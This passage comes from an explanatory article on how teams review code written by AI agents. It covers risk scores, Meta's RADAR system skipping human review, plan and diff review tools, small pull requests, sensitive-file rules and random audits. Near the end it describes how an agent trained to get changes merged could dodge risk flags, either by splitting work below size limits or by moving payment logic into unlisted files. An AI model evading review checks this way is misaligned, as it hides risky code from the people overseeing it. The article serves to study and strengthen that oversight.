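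Size was a poor guide to risk. On a score that combines the two error rates, the full model reached 0.85, while a version that used only the size and spread of the change reached 0.57. A version that used only the structure of the code, such as how deeply its conditions were nested, reached 0.81. This is a reason not to use predicted effort as a stand-in for risk, since size matters much more for effort than for risk.

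Kurup and colleagues tested the model on past changes, and it may do worse in live use. On a public dataset, 69% of the changes it flagged were risky.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes an early version of a risk score that Meta used in production to hold back changes resembling past causes of severe faults. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. If reviewers caught every harmful change among those they reviewed, each harmful change would have a 40% chance of getting through, compared with 90% under a random audit of the same size. If they caught half of them, the chances would be 70% and 95%.

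Meta's RADAR system uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. To skip it, most agent-written changes need a low score, approval from a model reviewer and compliance with fixed rules about their source and the code they touch. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes one-third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often.

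RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they would probably cause fewer incidents under any kind of review. The figures are therefore good evidence that the selection works, but weaker evidence that skipping human review did no harm. Meta could test whether it did by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues also report that safety did not decline when Meta raised the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they give only overall incident rates, not separate rates for before and after the increase.

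### Reviewing the plan first

For a coding agent, the top level of the work is usually the plan. People seem to examine plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the effect of involving people in planning and execution. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights, and didn't review code. Taking part helped them repair flawed plans and fix mistakes, though in some tasks they made the plan worse. It didn't help them judge when to trust the result, perhaps because wrong plans looked plausible.

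Approving a plan also covers only the actions that follow it. Agents often abandon planned steps, so requiring them to ask again at every departure could bring back most of the approval prompts. Developers seem to want a narrower rule. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions are ambiguous.

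In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) apply levels to the finished diff. They designed a review tool with 17 practitioners, who considered misplaced trust the most dangerous problem with AI-written changes. Agents present every line with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell which lines need a closer look.

The tool takes the reviewer through three levels:

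1. An *overview* shows the design of the change in diagrams, with a guided explanation of the agent's choices.
2. The *file analysis* rates the risk of each file and line, partly by how rarely people have changed it before. A model acting as a judge marks possible problems in red, yellow or green.
3. The *code snippet review* divides the change into chunks, the smallest sets of edits that still compile and pass the tests when applied on their own. It links each chunk to the relevant part of the request and of the agent's reasoning.

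For the billing fix, the engineer would first see that the agent chose to reuse the payment number, then see that the payment file is the riskiest, and then read the chunk that creates the number.

So far, the only evidence for the tool is practitioners' opinions. Heander and colleagues showed a video of a prototype to 43 practitioners, about a third of whom had taken part in the earlier workshops. Of the 43, 63% expected it to reduce the effort of reviewing and 52% the effort of deciding what to trust. Nobody used it to review a real change, so we don't know whether it helps people find defects. Models also produce the explanation and the judge's colours, and a green mark on a bad file could do the same damage as the green ticks in the Magentic-UI study.

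### Smaller changes and sensitive files

Reviewers often ask for agents' work in smaller pieces. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40% of the agent pull requests it examined combined several tasks, and that excessive size was among the three most common reasons for rejection. Of the reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 45% said they manage AI-written pull requests by asking for a smaller scope, queueing them or setting similar conditions.

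The controlled evidence that smaller changes help people find defects is weak. Di Biase and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, had 28 people review about 100 changed lines with three planted defects. Half saw one pull request that mixed two tasks, and the other half saw the same code split into two pull requests.

| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
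|---|---|---|
| Defects found (of 42) | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. An experiment this small could easily miss a real benefit, and 100 lines may be too few for splitting to matter much.

Bloomberg tried an agent called Pomona that makes deliberately small pull requests. According to *Pomona* (2026), the first team to use it accepted 32 of 39 pull requests in three months, 25 of them without any comment beyond the required review. The lack of comments could mean that the changes were easy to check or that nobody checked them closely. The team also started each run by hand to control the number of pull requests, which may have helped as much as keeping them small.

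Splitting a change probably helps most when it separates the risky part from the routine part. If 200 of the 1,200 lines in the billing diff handle payments, putting them in a separate pull request would cut the careful reading from three hours to half an hour. The reviewer would still have to consider how the two parts interact.

Rules about sensitive files are a simple way to find the risky part. RADAR never approves changes to code that falls under financial-reporting law, and it keeps agent tasks with "test" in their name from merging without a person, so that agents don't change the tests unsupervised. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they require extra human review for high-risk changes. None of this work measures what such rules achieve by themselves. The rules don't depend on the agent's opinion, but they miss danger in ordinary files. If the billing program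 uses a general rounding function, a mistake in that function can overcharge every customer even though no rule covers its file.

### Making late review useful

Review after the merge can still prevent most of the harm if the team can undo the change. A company with a bug that overcharges 20 customers a day owes 40 refunds if it finds the bug after two days and 600 if it takes a month. Late review helps less with the uploaded payment key, because replacing the key doesn't recover money that someone has already taken.

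Being able to undo changes also makes random audits more valuable. After finding one bad merge, the team can search for others with the same cause and revert them too. If ten bad merges share a cause, a 65% chance of catching at least one could become a 65% chance of removing most of them.

Some of this is in use. At Meta, agent-written changes that RADAR approves wait for a set time before they merge, and a person can still reject them. Some human-written changes merge first and are reviewed later. Adams and colleagues didn't measure the effect of either practice separately. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), some coding agents now save checkpoints that the user can return to. One developer quoted there keeps tasks small partly because large mixed changes are harder to undo. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more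 autonomy, 19% of the answers mentioned limiting or undoing damage. Their checkpoints for actions as well as code are still only a proposal.

Restoring old code doesn't bring back deleted customer records or recall an email. A company could therefore require permission only for actions it can't undo. In Anthropic's data, about 0.8% of actions are irreversible. At that rate, the billing company's ten daily runs of 400 steps would produce 32 prompts a day instead of 400, if something could reliably identify the irreversible actions.

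### Who decides what is risky

The 2016 paper already raised the main objection to all selective review, which is that if the agent judges the risk, its errors determine what people see.

Suppose the selection sends a share s of the bad changes to a reviewer who catches a share d of them. The share that gets through is

1 − s × d.

If 60% of bad changes are sent to review (s) and reviewers catch 50% of those (d), 70% of bad changes get through. A perfect reviewer would reduce this only to 40%, because 40% of bad changes are never sent to review.

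An agent is also likely to misjudge risk in the same places where it makes errors in the code. The billing agent that assumes the payment provider never retries a request will write a faulty fix and rate it as safe for the same reason. And if flagged changes take longer or fail more often, any training that rewards merged changes will favour those that avoid the flag. An agent could learn to split its work into pieces below the size limit, or to put payment logic in a file that isn't on the sensitive list. Training would then be optimising against the risk score, as it does with other proxies. None of these studies looked for this.

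A team can reduce the problem by having a separate system judge the risk from facts such as which files changed, rather than from the agent's description. It should also audit a random sample of the unflagged changes to learn what the selection misses. Random audits are slow when misses are rare. At Kurup and colleagues' error rates, about 11 of the 957 unflagged changes would be risky. If the team audited 100 of them and recognized every risky change it reviewed, it would find about one on average and have a 31% chance of finding none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need about 260 audits, or 780 hours at three hours each.
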